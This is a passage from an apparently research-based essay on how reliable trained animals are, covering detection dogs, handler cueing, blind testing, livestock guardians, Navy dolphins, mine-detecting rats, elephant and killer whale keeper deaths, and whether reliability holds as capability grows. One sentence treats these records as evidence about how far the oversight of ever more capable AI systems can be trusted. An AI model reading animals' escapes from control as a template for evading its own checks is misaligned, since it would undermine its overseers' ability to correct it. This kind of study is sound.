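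False alerts also rose, from 5 to 14 of the 104 harmless boxes (5% to 13%), which put them over the national standard's limit. The dogs may have become more inclined to alert in general, but this can't explain the whole gain in hit rate. Random extra alerts would have raised the hit rate by about nine percentage points, the same as the false alert rate, but it rose by 35.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the dogs learned from the training and how much from taking the test twice. The researchers also didn't retest the dogs weeks later. Even so, such a quick improvement suggests most of the dogs could smell what they had been missing. At a 62% hit rate, the teams still missed ten of the 26 explosives.

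### Learning the wrong smell

Karpinsky and colleagues found that marker pens and anti-static bags drew the most false alerts from the dogs. Trainers label containers of explosives with such pens and store explosives in such bags, so some dogs had probably learned the smell of the training equipment along with that of the explosives. Trainers can't see this mistake in everyday training, because the pens and bags are always in the same place as the explosives.

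Medical Detection Dogs, a British charity, taught six dogs to pick out urine from men with prostate cancer. All the cancer samples came from one hospital, while most of the healthy ones came from volunteers at the charity's events. Guest, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *A Lesson in Standardization*, report that the dogs seemed to learn the task well, alerting to 93.5% of the cancer samples and ignoring 87.9% of the healthy ones.

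Then the trainers added healthy samples from the hospital, and the share of healthy samples the dogs ignored fell to 67.3%. That average includes samples from the charity's events, so the dogs probably did even worse on the new ones.

The charity collected seven more samples with different combinations of factors such as where the urine was collected and who processed it. The method of processing had the largest effect. Hospital staff dipped a chemical test stick into each sample, whereas staff at the charity's events poured a little urine onto the stick. The dogs had apparently been alerting partly to the smell the stick left behind. After much more training, three dogs learned to ignore it. The charity rejected the other three.

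Even when every sample is collected in the same way, a dog can still memorize the samples. Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues (2014), in *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*, used urine collected at a single hospital by one procedure. Two of their ten dogs learned to choose a cancer sample from a row of four, and one of them chose correctly in 80% of its last 30 practice runs. The trainers were convinced that this dog could smell cancer.

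When the researchers gave that dog urine from men it had never smelled, it chose correctly in 2 of 15 rows. After eight more months of training, it got 2 of 16. The second dog got 4 of 16, the number expected from guessing. Both had probably memorized the smell of individual men. *Scent detection dogs as a novel method for oestrus detection*, a study of dogs trained to recognize when Tasmanian devils are ready to breed, also reports good results on training samples and poor results on new ones.

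These dogs kept doing what had earned them rewards, but their trainers were mistaken about what that was. Explosives trainers know what substance the dog is supposed to smell, so they can check for this mistake by hiding clean pens and empty bags. Someone training a dog to detect cancer doesn't know what cancer smells like, so the only safeguard is to test the dog on samples from new people, with nobody in the room who knows which samples come from people with cancer.

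### Which kinds of holding survive

Dogs retain their trained alert to a familiar target very well. Maughan and colleagues cite studies in which dogs remembered a trained smell for more than twelve months without practice, and in the Texas experiments even dogs that had largely given up searching still responded to the powder when they sniffed it. But dogs keep searching only in places where searching is sometimes rewarded. Training and planted targets can keep them searching, but someone has to arrange these for each workplace.

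Low error rates are harder to find. The laboratory dogs made few mistakes when targets were common, but the US teams made many. False alerts also make up a larger share of all alerts when targets are rare. If ten of 100,000 bags contained explosives, the best US team, with a hit rate of 88% and a false alert rate of 6%, would find about nine of the ten and give about 6,000 false alerts. Only about one alert in 680 would be real. Ordinary bags would probably cause fewer false alerts than the test items, which the researchers chose partly because they expected them to cause mistakes. But even at a false alert rate of 0.6%, only about one alert in 70 would be real.

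New conditions harm detection dogs' performance the most. Dogs that seemed fully trained can fail when faced with a layer of tape, an unfamiliar source of TNT or urine from a different man, and their trainers often don't find out until someone changes the test. As the sealed boxes suggest, some of these failures can be fixed quickly once someone notices them.

There is less evidence on whether dogs keep searching without supervision. The Texas dogs worked off leash with nobody to make them search, and most soon stopped searching the room with few targets. The certified dogs finished nearly every search when targets were just as rare, but they had years of experience and a handler who sent them back to the boxes, so their results don't show what they would have done alone.

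## How much of the reliability comes from people

The certified explosives dogs may have kept searching for rare targets partly because their handlers sent them back to the boxes. This fits the view that reliability comes from the animal, its handler and the institution that trains, tests and replaces both, all working together. If so, a dog's good record is weak evidence of how the dog would behave by itself.

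### What people supply

The drug detection dogs of the New South Wales police in Australia show how much upkeep a trained behavior can need. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006), a study of the dogs' first two years under the Act, describes the routine. After initial training, the dogs train every week and take an accuracy test every three months. They get food only when they indicate a drug, which they usually do by sitting down. On days off, the handler brings out a drug scent so that the dog can earn its meal. In training, a dog that indicates the wrong container gets a jerk on the lead and a sharp "No!"

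People keep rewarding, retraining and recertifying the animals, and they correct mistakes on the spot. They also remove animals that fail, as guide dog schools do when they withdraw a dog.

Some dogs depend on one person. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs found significantly fewer targets with a second handler than with their usual one, and three did not work for the second handler at all. The Brelands' animals, which had many trainers, did not have this problem, but a police dog usually has one handler.

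Handlers also have to read the dog. Concha, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses*, filmed ten dogs sniffing a row of samples while the handler stood behind a screen. The dogs sniffed targets they failed to alert to for 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 0.27 seconds for samples they correctly ignored. They had apparently noticed something about many of the targets they missed. A handler who knows the dog well might catch such a hesitation and send the dog back for another sniff. But a handler watching this closely may also see an alert that isn't there if they expect a target.

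### The church experiment

Handlers can also tell a dog where to alert without meaning to. In *Cueing and Probable Cause*, Ensminger and Papet (2011) call this cueing and list things Papet saw handlers do while testing dog teams: slowing down, staring at a likely spot, tightening the leash or reaching for the reward too soon. Ordinary operant conditioning can teach a dog to respond to these signals. If, during training, a handler knows where the drugs are and always slows down there, the handler's pace predicts the reward as well as the smell does.

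Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether handlers' expectations matter, using 18 certified teams from law enforcement agencies. The teams searched four rooms in a church that none of them had visited before. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target in two of the rooms. In fact there were no drugs or explosives in any of them, so every alert was wrong. The rooms differed as follows:

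- nothing added
- red paper
- hidden sausage and tennis balls, to attract the dogs
- red paper at the same spot as the sausage and balls

Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time. An observer who did not know how the rooms differed recorded where the handler called an alert. The handlers called 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches produced none, according to the trade site AviationPros. One team seems to have made no false alerts. If so, it accounts for eight of those 21 searches, and the other 17 teams gave at least one false alert in 123 of their 136 searches, or 90%.

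The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, as one would expect if the handlers believed there might be targets in every room. The paper mainly affected where handlers reported alerts. In the rooms with paper, they reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere, and more at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls.

Among other criticisms, Ensminger and Papet note that the researchers, to keep up the deception, carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into every room and briefly set them down by the door, which may have left traces. The researchers replied that no dog had alerted near the door. Traces there also can't explain why alerts clustered at the red paper, though they might have added to the total number of alerts.

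A more serious problem is that there is no video, so nobody can check whether the dogs alerted at the paper, perhaps because their handlers cued them, or whether the handlers called alerts that the dogs never gave. The experiment also had no group of handlers who believed the rooms were empty, so it can't show how many of the 225 alerts came from the handlers' expectations. It is good evidence that a handler's belief can affect where an alert is called, but not that expectations cause most false alerts in police work.

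Lit, a former dog handler, said in a news release from the researchers' university (UC Davis, 2011) that the findings did not mean such teams couldn't do their jobs. She wanted someone to repeat the study with cameras. Many in the profession reacted angrily, and Lit later called the study "a real career-ender" (KUNR, *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs*, 2017). The researcher Cynthia Otto, quoted by the radio station WSIU, recalled that people felt the handlers had been duped.

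### Handlers who knew part of the answer

Nine years later, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) ran what they describe as the first follow-up, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, this time with video. They asked 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, which compete in scent-detection events, to search three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. They gave the handlers only true information. About half knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and the others knew only that there were three areas.

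Sport teams that didn't know the number of targets spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than those that did, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. But knowing the number did not significantly change the rate of false alerts among sport or professional teams. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and so could work out that the third area was empty, yet two of them still called an alert there.

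This is compatible with the church experiment because DeChant and colleagues tested a much weaker influence. The church handlers believed they knew the exact spot, while DeChant's informed handlers knew only the total number of targets. Many had also missed a target earlier, so they could not tell which area was empty. Afterwards, the two groups reported having had similar expectations of finding something in the third area. With only ten professional teams in each group, the study may also have failed to detect a real difference.

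The high false alert rates are worrying in themselves. Misleading a handler may add to false alerts, but these teams gave many even when nobody had misled their handlers.

### Drug dogs in New South Wales

Police in New South Wales search many people after a dog picks them out, so the state's records show how often the searches find drugs. The Ombudsman counted 10,211 indications by 17 dogs from 2002 to 2004. The NSW Police Force's *Statistics for searches, detections and admissions following drug dog indications* cover eight later years, and InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) reports figures the police gave a member of the state parliament.

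Separate figures cover strip searches. Vumbaca, Lee and Raj (2025) compiled ten years of police data for two organizations that want the practice restricted, and AAP's *'Ineffective, inaccurate': strip searches in spotlight* reports the main results. The figures for the two most recent years come from a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026).

| Period | Searches after a dog's indication | Number | Drugs found | Source |
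|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | All | 10,211 indications | 26% | NSW Ombudsman |
| 2011–12 to 2018–19 | All | 100,047 | 33% | NSW Police Force |
| 2013 to June 2023 | All | Over 94,000 | About 25% | InDaily |
| 2014–2023 | Strip searches | About 6,700 | 40% | AAP |
| 2024 | Strip searches | 355 | 61% | NSW Parliament |
| 2025 | Strip searches | 213 | 62% | NSW Parliament |

The police statistics record about 24,300 finds in the six years from 2013–14, but the figures in InDaily imply only about 23,000 in more than ten years. The two sets must measure different things, so the records can't give a rate much more precise than between a quarter and a third.

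The share of searches that find no drugs, two-thirds or more, is not the dogs' error rate, because a dog may correctly smell a drug that a person used or carried earlier, or the police may fail to find a drug that is there. In the eight years of police statistics, officers found no drugs but recorded an admission of recent drug use or possession in 55% of searches. Only 12% of searches produced neither drugs nor an admission.

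Those admissions are weak evidence, though. When the police used them to claim 70% accuracy in the early years, the Ombudsman objected that some of the admitted drug use dated back months or even years. Other people had only been near cannabis smoke, which the police said they did not train the dogs to detect. A dog that smells last night's cannabis may have a good sense of smell, but it has not done its job of finding someone carrying drugs.

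Here too, a larger share of alerts are false when targets are rare, as with luggage. *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds* reports a controlled test of 34 dogs in which Belgian Malinois found about 98% of the targets and gave false alerts at a rate of 4%. If a dog performed equally well in a crowd of 1,000 people, 20 of whom had drugs, it would pick out about 20 people with drugs and 39 without, so only about a third of the searches would find drugs.

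Nobody can work out the dogs' real hit rate or false alert rate from the police records, because the police didn't record how many people the dogs walked past. If one search in three finds drugs, the dog could be very good and working in a mostly drug-free crowd, or poor and working in a crowd where drugs are common.

The success rate also depends on decisions by police. The dogs' indications led to drugs 39% of the time at dance parties and 23% in pubs and other licensed premises. Strip searches after an indication fell from an average of about 670 a year in 2014–2023 to 213 in 2025, while the share that found drugs rose from 40% to 62%. The most likely explanation is that officers became more selective about whom to strip-search, not that the dogs improved.

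The handlers may have made the dogs less reliable. The police told the Ombudsman that a handler fed a dog in the field only once the person was confirmed to have drugs. But the Ombudsman's staff, who watched nearly 100 hours of operations, saw handlers usually feed the dog at every indication. The handler normally moved on to the next person before the search was over, so waiting for the result would have delayed the reward. A dog fed this way learns that sitting next to people earns food, whether or not they have drugs. Some handlers later stopped feeding dogs for detecting traces of drugs, and one of them thought the change had confused her dog.

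Individual dogs' success rates ranged from 7% to 56%, even though the dogs had close, constant supervision and a test every three months. They worked in different places with different handlers, so the records can't show how much of that gap was due to the dogs themselves. The police ran the tests without any outside check, and the Ombudsman recommended independent accreditation.

### Testing without hints

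In a good test, the handler doesn't know where the targets are. In a single-blind test, the examiner does know. In a double-blind test, nobody in the room knows, so nobody can give the dog a hint.

DeChant and colleagues had an examiner who knew the target's location either watch the search or face the wall. Accuracy was similar in both conditions, which suggests that a careful examiner can avoid giving hints. But their examiner was a researcher who knew about cueing, and a colleague of the handler who wanted the team to pass might be less careful.

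Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a double-blind certification in which the roll of a die decides where the drugs go, so several searches in a row may have no drugs. Techdirt's *Drug Dog Testing Process Eliminates Handler Bias. Unsurprisingly, Cops Don't Like it* (2017), a hostile article that quotes Helfers at length, reports that some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers could not accept that there was nothing to find. They kept leading the dog around the car, and Helfers thought the handlers might have seen an alert that wasn't there.

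Tests like this would catch handlers who use the dog to confirm what they already believe. One officer in the same article said his department's dogs alerted about 99% of the time because the officers already knew what was in the car. A dog that nearly always agrees with its handler adds very little information, even if it has a good nose. MPR News (2023) reports that double-blind testing has been slow to catch on and that handlers often resent it.

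### Guarding dogs alone with sheep

All of these dogs worked within a few yards of a person. Livestock-guarding dogs are the clearest example of dogs that work without people nearby, since farmers may leave them with a flock for days. Farmers usually raise the puppies among sheep so that the dogs treat the flock as companions. The dogs bark at predators and chase them off without a command.

Linda van Bommel and Chris Johnson put GPS collars on free-ranging Maremma sheepdogs on three Australian properties for *Where Do Livestock Guardian Dogs Go?* (2014). With little supervision, the dogs spent about 90% of their time in the sheep paddocks. They mostly left at night, and the researchers think these trips may help the dogs defend a territory around the flock. Time in the paddock is a useful measure of whether a dog stays on the job, but it doesn't measure whether the dog stops predators.

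Most of the evidence on how well livestock guarding dogs work comes from farmers. In a survey by Jeffrey Green and Roger Woodruff, published in 1988, American livestock producers rated 71% of 763 guarding dogs very effective, 21% somewhat effective and 8% not effective. These ratings are owners' opinions, the survey had no comparison group, and people whose dogs failed early may have been less likely to take part.

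A livestock guarding dog gets fed whether or not a predator comes, so food isn't a reward for guarding. The dog keeps working because it is attached to the sheep and hostile to intruders, and the farmer doesn't need to reinforce either. This also makes failures harder to correct. Young dogs sometimes chase and bite sheep in play, and because farmers supervise the dogs by checking the flock, they may find out only from an injured lamb. They can then tie the dog up, move it in with older animals or get rid of it.

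### Navy dolphins and sea lions

The US Navy has trained bottlenose dolphins and California sea lions since around 1960. Dolphins search for mines with their natural sonar, and sea lions attach recovery lines to practice mines and other equipment on the seabed. Trainers release the animals from boats into open water, where they could swim away.

The Navy has said that only a handful of its mine-hunting animals have failed to return in decades of frequent releases. This record is strong evidence that the animals come back but weak evidence that they search well, because the Navy has published much less about how many mines they miss.

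Sam Ridgway and colleagues (2022) put cameras on Navy dolphins and filmed two of them catching 109 wild fish while swimming freely in San Diego Bay. The trainers still got the animals back, so hunger alone can't explain why the dolphins return. Guide dogs that scavenge also act on instinct while still doing their work. The dolphins' food, company and daily routine are all at the Navy's pens, which gives them other reasons to return.

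Dolphins that search for mines in open water are also alone for less time than one might expect. A dolphin leaves the boat on a signal, searches, and comes back to report whether it found anything, so its trainer can reward it after each trip. But the trainer can't stop it from chasing a fish on the way. If it wrongly reports that an area is clear, a ship may hit a mine. If it doesn't come back, the trainers have to call or search for it.

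### Rats in minefields

APOPO, a charity based in Tanzania, trains African giant pouched rats to smell the explosive in landmines. The rats are too light to set off a mine. Each rat wears a harness attached to a line between two handlers, who stand on safe ground. When it smells explosive, it scratches at the soil. In training, a rat gets a click and a piece of food for a correct scratch.

The rats' record is the best measured of the three. Alan Poling and colleagues (2011), in *Using Trained Pouched Rats to Detect Land Mines*, report that in 2009 the rats searched 93,400 square meters in Mozambique and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People then searched the same ground with metal detectors and found no mines that the rats had missed. The rats gave 0.33 false alarms per 100 square meters, or roughly 310 in all, about three for every real find. This met the international standard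 for mine-detection animals. It makes sense to accept several false alarms to avoid one miss, because a false alarm requires some careful digging but a missed mine can kill.

The rats face the same problem as explosives dogs, because most of the ground has nothing in it. Handlers also can't reward a find in a real minefield, since they don't yet know whether it is right. APOPO therefore keeps training the rats on ground where it has buried mines. Before a rat starts work, it must pass a blind test, in which its handlers don't know where the mines are. A rat that fails goes back to training or doesn't work. More than one rat usually searches the same ground, so another rat may find a mine that the first one misses.

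### Is close supervision necessary?

These animals show that a person doesn't have to watch and correct every act. A guarding dog can work for days without instructions, and a dolphin can work out of its trainer's sight. But each has a reason to stay on task, and someone eventually checks the result. The guarding dog works alone the longest, and its job is the closest to what it would do anyway, as the Brelands' principle would predict. The IQ Zoo's chickens also performed without a trainer, but only a short act that a machine rewarded.

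Close supervision without good checks can be less reliable than good checks with less supervision. The drug dogs in New South Wales worked on a leash with a handler all day, but the handler often fed them before anyone knew whether they were right. The rats' handlers know less about where the targets are and can correct the rats less in the field, but blind tests and a second search can reveal the rats' mistakes.

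Even a blind test would miss a dog that searches well on the training ground but badly at work, as dogs did in the experiments with rare targets. An agency would have to test the dog where it normally works, without telling the handler.

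## Whether reliability survives greater strength and intelligence

Skeptics argue that animal training looks safe because most trained animals are weak or simple enough for people to contain their failures. A handler can usually hold back a guide dog that lunges at a cat, and a pouched rat is too small to do much harm. If the skeptics are right, the same methods should give worse results with elephants and killer whales, and the guide dog's record would be weak evidence about AI systems, whose capabilities keep rising.

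### Strength, problem-solving and freedom

Capability covers an animal's strength, its ability to solve problems and its freedom to act. Each should lead to a different kind of trouble.

Strength makes a failure more harmful, though there is no obvious reason why it should make failures more frequent. The Brelands' pigs ruined a show when they dropped their coins, but an elephant that ignores its training for two seconds can kill its keeper.

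Animals that are better at solving problems should fail in more varied ways. A clever animal may get around a control in a way its trainers didn't foresee, and may remember what worked. Managers at SeaWorld, the American marine park company, warned one another for years not to let killer whales "rehearse" aggression.

A failure is harder to stop when the animal is free to act. A police officer can drag a leashed dog away from someone, but a trainer held underwater by a killer whale has to wait for it to let go.

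These combine roughly as follows:

expected harm per hour = failures per hour × share of failures that nobody stops in time × harm from each unstopped failure

Training mainly reduces how often an animal fails, and has less effect on how much harm a failure does. A strong animal in an environment that suits it can therefore be more dangerous than a weak one on a leash, even if it fails less often.

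### Elephants

*The Changing Face of Elephant Management in the United States* (Priest, 1994) reports that elephants had killed 17 American keepers since 1976, eight of them in the previous five years. Most keepers then used a method called free contact, in which they walked among the elephants and their lives depended on the animals' obedience. They used rewards, and sometimes a hooked pole, to get each elephant to accept them as dominant.

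About one death a year is a lot for such a small occupation. Toscano (1997), in *Dangerous Jobs*, put the number of elephant trainers in the United States at about 600. In some years two trainers die, which would mean a rate of 333 per 100,000, or 68 times that of the typical worker. At Priest's average the rate is about 157 per 100,000, still higher than the 104 that Toscano gives for commercial fishing, the deadliest job in his table.

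CBS News reports a lower estimate from a study by the elephant specialist John Lehnhardt, which found that elephant handlers were three times as likely to die at work as front-line police officers. With Toscano's figures for police, the ratio would be more than nine to one. Lehnhardt may have counted many more handlers, or used a higher death rate for officers on patrol.

Some of those killed were experts in familiar surroundings. Born Free USA's *Dangerous and Endangered* (2022) describes how, in 2013, an elephant named Patience killed a Missouri keeper with more than 30 years' experience. He was trying to lure her down a chute that keepers used several times a day when she lunged and trampled him. Born Free USA campaigns on animal welfare and chose the case to make a point, but the case shows that long practice by both keeper and animal doesn't rule out a sudden failure.

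### Killer whales

Keller and Marian Breland produced the first trained-whale shows in 1957, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. SeaWorld later also used operant conditioning to train its killer whales. After a 1987 accident in which one whale landed on another whale's rider, it adopted a reward-based program across its parks. New trainers waited at least 18 months before coming within five feet of a whale. To teach whales to ignore people in the water, trainers rewarded them for swimming past, first with nobody in the pool, then with someone ankle-deep, and eventually with someone swimming and trying to distract them.

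In February 2010, a 12,000-pound male orca named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau off a shallow platform at SeaWorld's Orlando park and killed her. Two months earlier, Keto, a SeaWorld orca on loan to a park in Tenerife, had killed a trainer there. The US Labor Department cited SeaWorld for exposing its trainers to a known danger, and the company replied that its training had made the work safe. The resulting case, *Secretary of Labor v. SeaWorld of Florida, LLC*, made much of the company's safety record public. An administrative law judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission decided it in 2012.

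Chuck Tompkins, who oversaw training at all of SeaWorld's parks, testified that the company could predict its whales' behavior more than 98% of the time. He multiplied 20 whales by 10 sessions a day, 365 days and 22 years to get 1.6 million sessions, and compared this with 12 injuries. That is one injury in about 134,000 sessions, which would be a success rate above 99.999%. At a 98% success rate, 32,000 sessions would have gone wrong.

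The judge gave the calculation no weight. A session could be anything from a 20-minute show to moving a whale to a back pool, and the number of sessions per day was a guess. The calculation counted only injuries as failures, although SeaWorld's parks had filed 100 incident reports between 1988 and 2009, many about close calls. Trainers decided for themselves what to report, and Tompkins conceded the company had missed some incidents. The decision is also inconsistent about whether the 12 injuries include the death in Tenerife.

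SeaWorld's emergency signals are better evidence than its percentages. Whales learned to leave whatever they were doing and swim over when a trainer slapped the water or played an underwater tone. The head of animal training at Orlando said the response to the slap was probably the whales' most heavily rewarded behavior, and trainers rehearsed it constantly. The signals failed in both deaths and in two other attacks, in 2004 and 2006. These were among the worst incidents, so they exaggerate the failure rate, because a whale that came when called would have ended the trouble early. But after the 2004 attack, a SeaWorld manager wrote of being unable to recall any whale responding to such signals in that kind of incident. Like the explosives dogs faced with taped boxes, the whales had learned a response that didn't carry over to a new condition. Trainers could fix the dogs' problem by practicing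 with taped boxes, but nobody can safely practice with a whale that is attacking.

SeaWorld also trained its staff to spot warning signs, such as a whale avoiding eye contact or changing its pace, but SeaWorld's own employees said Tilikum showed none. The trained behavior of the Brelands' pigs, by contrast, got worse over weeks.

It isn't clear that instinct caused the attack. David Duffus, a scientist who studies wild killer whales and testified for the government, said that it resembled about 100 hunts he had seen. SeaWorld's expert thought Tilikum had grabbed Brancheau's floating hair out of curiosity. That fits poorly with testimony from SeaWorld's own head of training, who said the whale had been around loose ponytails for 19 years without reacting. Still, no killer whale is known to have killed a person in the wild, so even if Tilikum treated Brancheau as prey, he was not returning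 to his species' normal treatment of people.

SeaWorld tended to blame its trainers. Its incident form had a question about whether the employee's acts had contributed, and one reviewer recalled a suggestion to drop it because the answer was always yes. A company can't find faults in its method if it treats every failure as a trainer's mistake. SeaWorld also pressured trainers to continue shows. In 1999 a vice president criticized two trainers for ending a show early after a whale named Kasatka tried to grab one of them. In 2006 Kasatka seized the same man by the foot and repeatedly pulled him underwater over about eight minutes.

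The judge upheld the citation but cut the proposed fine from $70,000 to $7,000 because he considered SeaWorld a safety-conscious employer. In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one that training alone had not been enough. The majority noted that Duffus himself accepted that conditioning often reduced the risk, but he had told the hearing, "My point is that it does not work all the time." The dissenting judge, Brett Kavanaugh, compared the shows to football and bull riding and questioned who should decide that willing performers face too much risk. The appeals court only had to decide whether enough evidence supported the decision, so its ruling isn't a separate estimate of how reliable the whales were.

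Tilikum was unusual because he had been involved in a trainer's death at a Canadian park in 1991, and SeaWorld never let trainers swim with him. But other whales, including Keto and Kasatka, were also involved in incidents, and a substantial share of the Orlando whales had at least one on file.

### Capuchin helpers

Capuchin monkeys are good at solving problems but not very strong. Helping Hands, a Boston charity that began as a research project at Tufts University in 1979, trained them to fetch objects, turn pages and help with drinks for people with severe disabilities. The founders chose capuchins because they weigh only six or seven pounds, learn quickly and aren't typically aggressive, according to Brain & Life, a magazine about neurological conditions. The Muscular Dystrophy Association says the monkeys grew up with foster families and more than 160 people had received one. The charity,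 now called Envisioning Access, says in *Our Legacy* that it closely supervised each monkey's behavior after placement.

*Nonhuman primates as assistance animals*, a policy of the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), nevertheless opposes the practice because of the animals' welfare, the potential for serious injury and the risk of spreading disease. The AVMA now marks the policy as under review. According to the HSVMA, another veterinary association, the AVMA even withheld support from a bill restricting the primate trade, which it had earlier backed, because the bill exempted helper monkeys.

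Disabled World reports that the program stopped placing monkeys in 2021. In its announcement, Helping Hands cited better technology, the age of its monkeys, and laws that kept primates off planes and out of homes in most states. It didn't mention bites or disobedience, though safety worries may well have contributed to those laws. Without a count of bites or failed placements, nobody can say whether the monkeys were less reliable than assistance dogs. But four decades of placements suggest that a clever, undomesticated animal can work in a home if it is small and someone keeps checking on it.

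### Police dogs

Dogs are domesticated, yet police dogs injure many people because police train them to bite. Loder and Meixner (2019) estimated from hospital data that police dog bites sent roughly 3,600 people a year to American emergency rooms between 2005 and 2013. Handlers presumably wanted many of these bites. The estimate doesn't separate those from bites on bystanders, other officers or suspects who had already surrendered, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of unintended bites.

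Police departments also differ in how much they leave to the dog's judgment. Under "bite and hold", the dog bites the suspect and holds on until the handler tells it to let go. Under "bark and hold", it barks at a suspect who keeps still and bites only if the suspect runs or attacks. When Charles Mesloh compared Florida police agencies in 2006, the bark-and-hold dogs bit more often per apprehension, even though their method sounds gentler. One possible reason is that the dog has to judge for itself whether a frightened person is keeping still. The agencies may also have differed in other ways, such as which suspects they sent dogs after.

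### Putting a barrier between animal and keeper

After elephants killed keepers, zoos changed where the keeper stands. In 1989 a consultant suggested that the San Diego zoos try the reward training that marine parks used. In a 45-day pilot, two bull elephants that keepers had for years considered too risky to handle learned well. In January 1991, before the next trial, an elephant at the same park stepped on and killed the keeper Pam Orsi. The zoo then tested the method on four elephants, including some its managers considered the worst cases, and in October 1992 began managing a large group with the method.

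In this system, called protected contact, the keeper stays outside the enclosure. The elephant learns to touch a foam target for food, then to hold a foot or an ear at an opening in the barrier while the keeper trims the foot or draws blood. It can walk away at any time. Priest reports that keepers could get access to Chico, an African bull, nearly 100% of the time, with a slight dip during musth, a period when bull elephants become more aggressive. He was describing his own institution's program before its evaluation was finished, and he gives no injury rates.

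Elephant keepers still relied on training for foot care and blood tests, but no longer relied on it to keep themselves alive. If an elephant refuses to cooperate behind a barrier, the keeper loses a few minutes. The Brelands' cage similarly limited the consequences when their baseball hens' training failed.

SeaWorld took a similar approach after Brancheau died. It kept its trainers out of the water during shows and had them work with Tilikum from behind a barrier or ten feet away. The D.C. Circuit noted that he could still perform almost all the same behaviors. His training was good enough for shows, although it wasn't reliable enough to keep his trainers safe.

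The Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA), which accredits American zoos, endorsed protected contact in principle in 1993 but did not require it until September 2014. Its elephant standards (AZA, 2012) made barriers or restraints compulsory from that date and allowed no variances after June 2017, though keepers may still share space with elephants in certain defined circumstances. "There were simply too many accidents," a spokesman said, as quoted by the International Business Times.

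The evidence that barriers have saved lives is surprisingly thin. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Most Dangerous Jobs?* (2017) says that in most years no elephant trainer dies, which would be an improvement on Priest's figure of one a year, but it gives no counts. Ban, Nogami and Takami (2022), in *Accidental injuries and deaths due to animals at Japanese zoos*, found 107 accidents reported in newspapers since 1950, with 25 deaths. They expect elephant accidents to fall as zoos adopt protected contact.

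Their study also shows the limits of barriers. Most accidents to keepers happened while they were in an enclosure with elephants or operating the doors of big-cat enclosures. With the cats, the keeper's safety depends on a person closing the right door every time. Some jobs allow no barrier at all, such as guiding, where the dog has to walk beside its handler.

### The case for domestication

Dogs are much better than chickens at working with people and also more dependable, which is evidence against the idea that cleverness makes training fail. Something other than capability must matter, and the obvious candidate is domestication. Consistent with this, hand-raised wolves look to people for help less than dogs do. SeaWorld's trainer manual warned that the animals "are not domesticated". Elephants are not domesticated either, in the sense of being bred for temperament over many generations.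 The AVMA notes that people have long trained them for war, logging and ceremonies, but training individuals doesn't change what the next generation inherits.

Cattle are domesticated and far stronger than a person, and they kill around 20 people a year in the United States. Toscano counted about 2.3 million farm workers. If only a tenth of them worked with cattle, the death rate would be about 9 per 100,000, compared with about 157 for elephant trainers. The calculation is crude, and farmers ask much less of a cow than a circus asks of an elephant, but the difference suggests that domestication greatly reduces the danger of a strong animal without removing it.

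Some kinds of reliability don't require domestication, however. Navy dolphins are strong, clever and free to swim away, but nearly all of them come back.

Defenders of training can also point out that serious incidents are rare per hour worked. If 600 elephant trainers each work 2,000 hours a year, Priest's figures work out to one death in about 1.3 million hours. Even if Tompkins overcounted SeaWorld's sessions tenfold, there was only one injury in over 13,000 sessions. Many detection dogs fail much more often, and even the best US explosives team missed 12% of its targets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SeaWorld counted injuries and not every ignored signal. Still, there is little sign that stronger or cleverer animals are less reliable from one act to the next, though their rare failures do much more harm.

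A low risk per hour can still add up to a high one over a career. At Priest's average rate, a trainer who worked with elephants for 30 years would have about a 1 in 22 chance of dying on the job. Among American workers overall, there is about one death on the job for every 41 million hours worked.

### Could anyone separate the causes?

Elephants and killer whales differ from dogs in strength, intelligence, domestication and training all at once, so their records can't show which of these matters most. A better test would change one at a time:

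- Domestication: give dogs and hand-raised wolves of similar size the same training and the same job.
- Strength: compare large and small dogs from similar breeding programs.
- Problem-solving: compare species of similar size and temperament that differ in how well they solve new problems.
- Training: use two methods on similar elephants, with the same barriers.

Accident records can't replace these experiments. According to National Geographic, big cats in American zoos injured or killed people on 41 occasions from 1990 to 2016, with five deaths, while primates injured people on 15 occasions, with no deaths. Primates are generally the better problem-solvers, but the comparison is weak evidence that problem-solving matters less than predatory strength, because zoos keep many small monkeys and the figures don't show how long keepers spent near either group.

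The changes that keepers made are no easier to interpret. San Diego introduced barriers and reward training together, so their effects can't be separated. SeaWorld began filing incident reports only after the 1987 accident that also led it to change its training, so there are no earlier reports for comparison. Priest quotes the AZA's elephant group as blaming inconsistent handling for most unmanageable elephants. That would make training quality the main cause, but the group was giving an opinion, not reporting a controlled comparison. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* (Fernandez and Martin, 2022) found that reward training is now common in zoos but that only a handful of publications have tested its effects.

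The available records have different gaps:

| Record | What it counts | Why it can't separate the causes |
|---|---|---|
| SeaWorld, 1988–2009 | 100 incident reports | One species; trainers chose what to report; hours of contact unknown |
| Toscano | Elephant trainers' deaths in a bad year | Too few deaths for a stable rate; no injuries |
| Ban and colleagues | 107 accidents at Japanese zoos | Newspaper reports; hours of contact unknown |
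| elephant.se's *Elephant attacks* | 248 accidents and attacks, 166 of them fatal | Mostly fatal cases; one type of animal |

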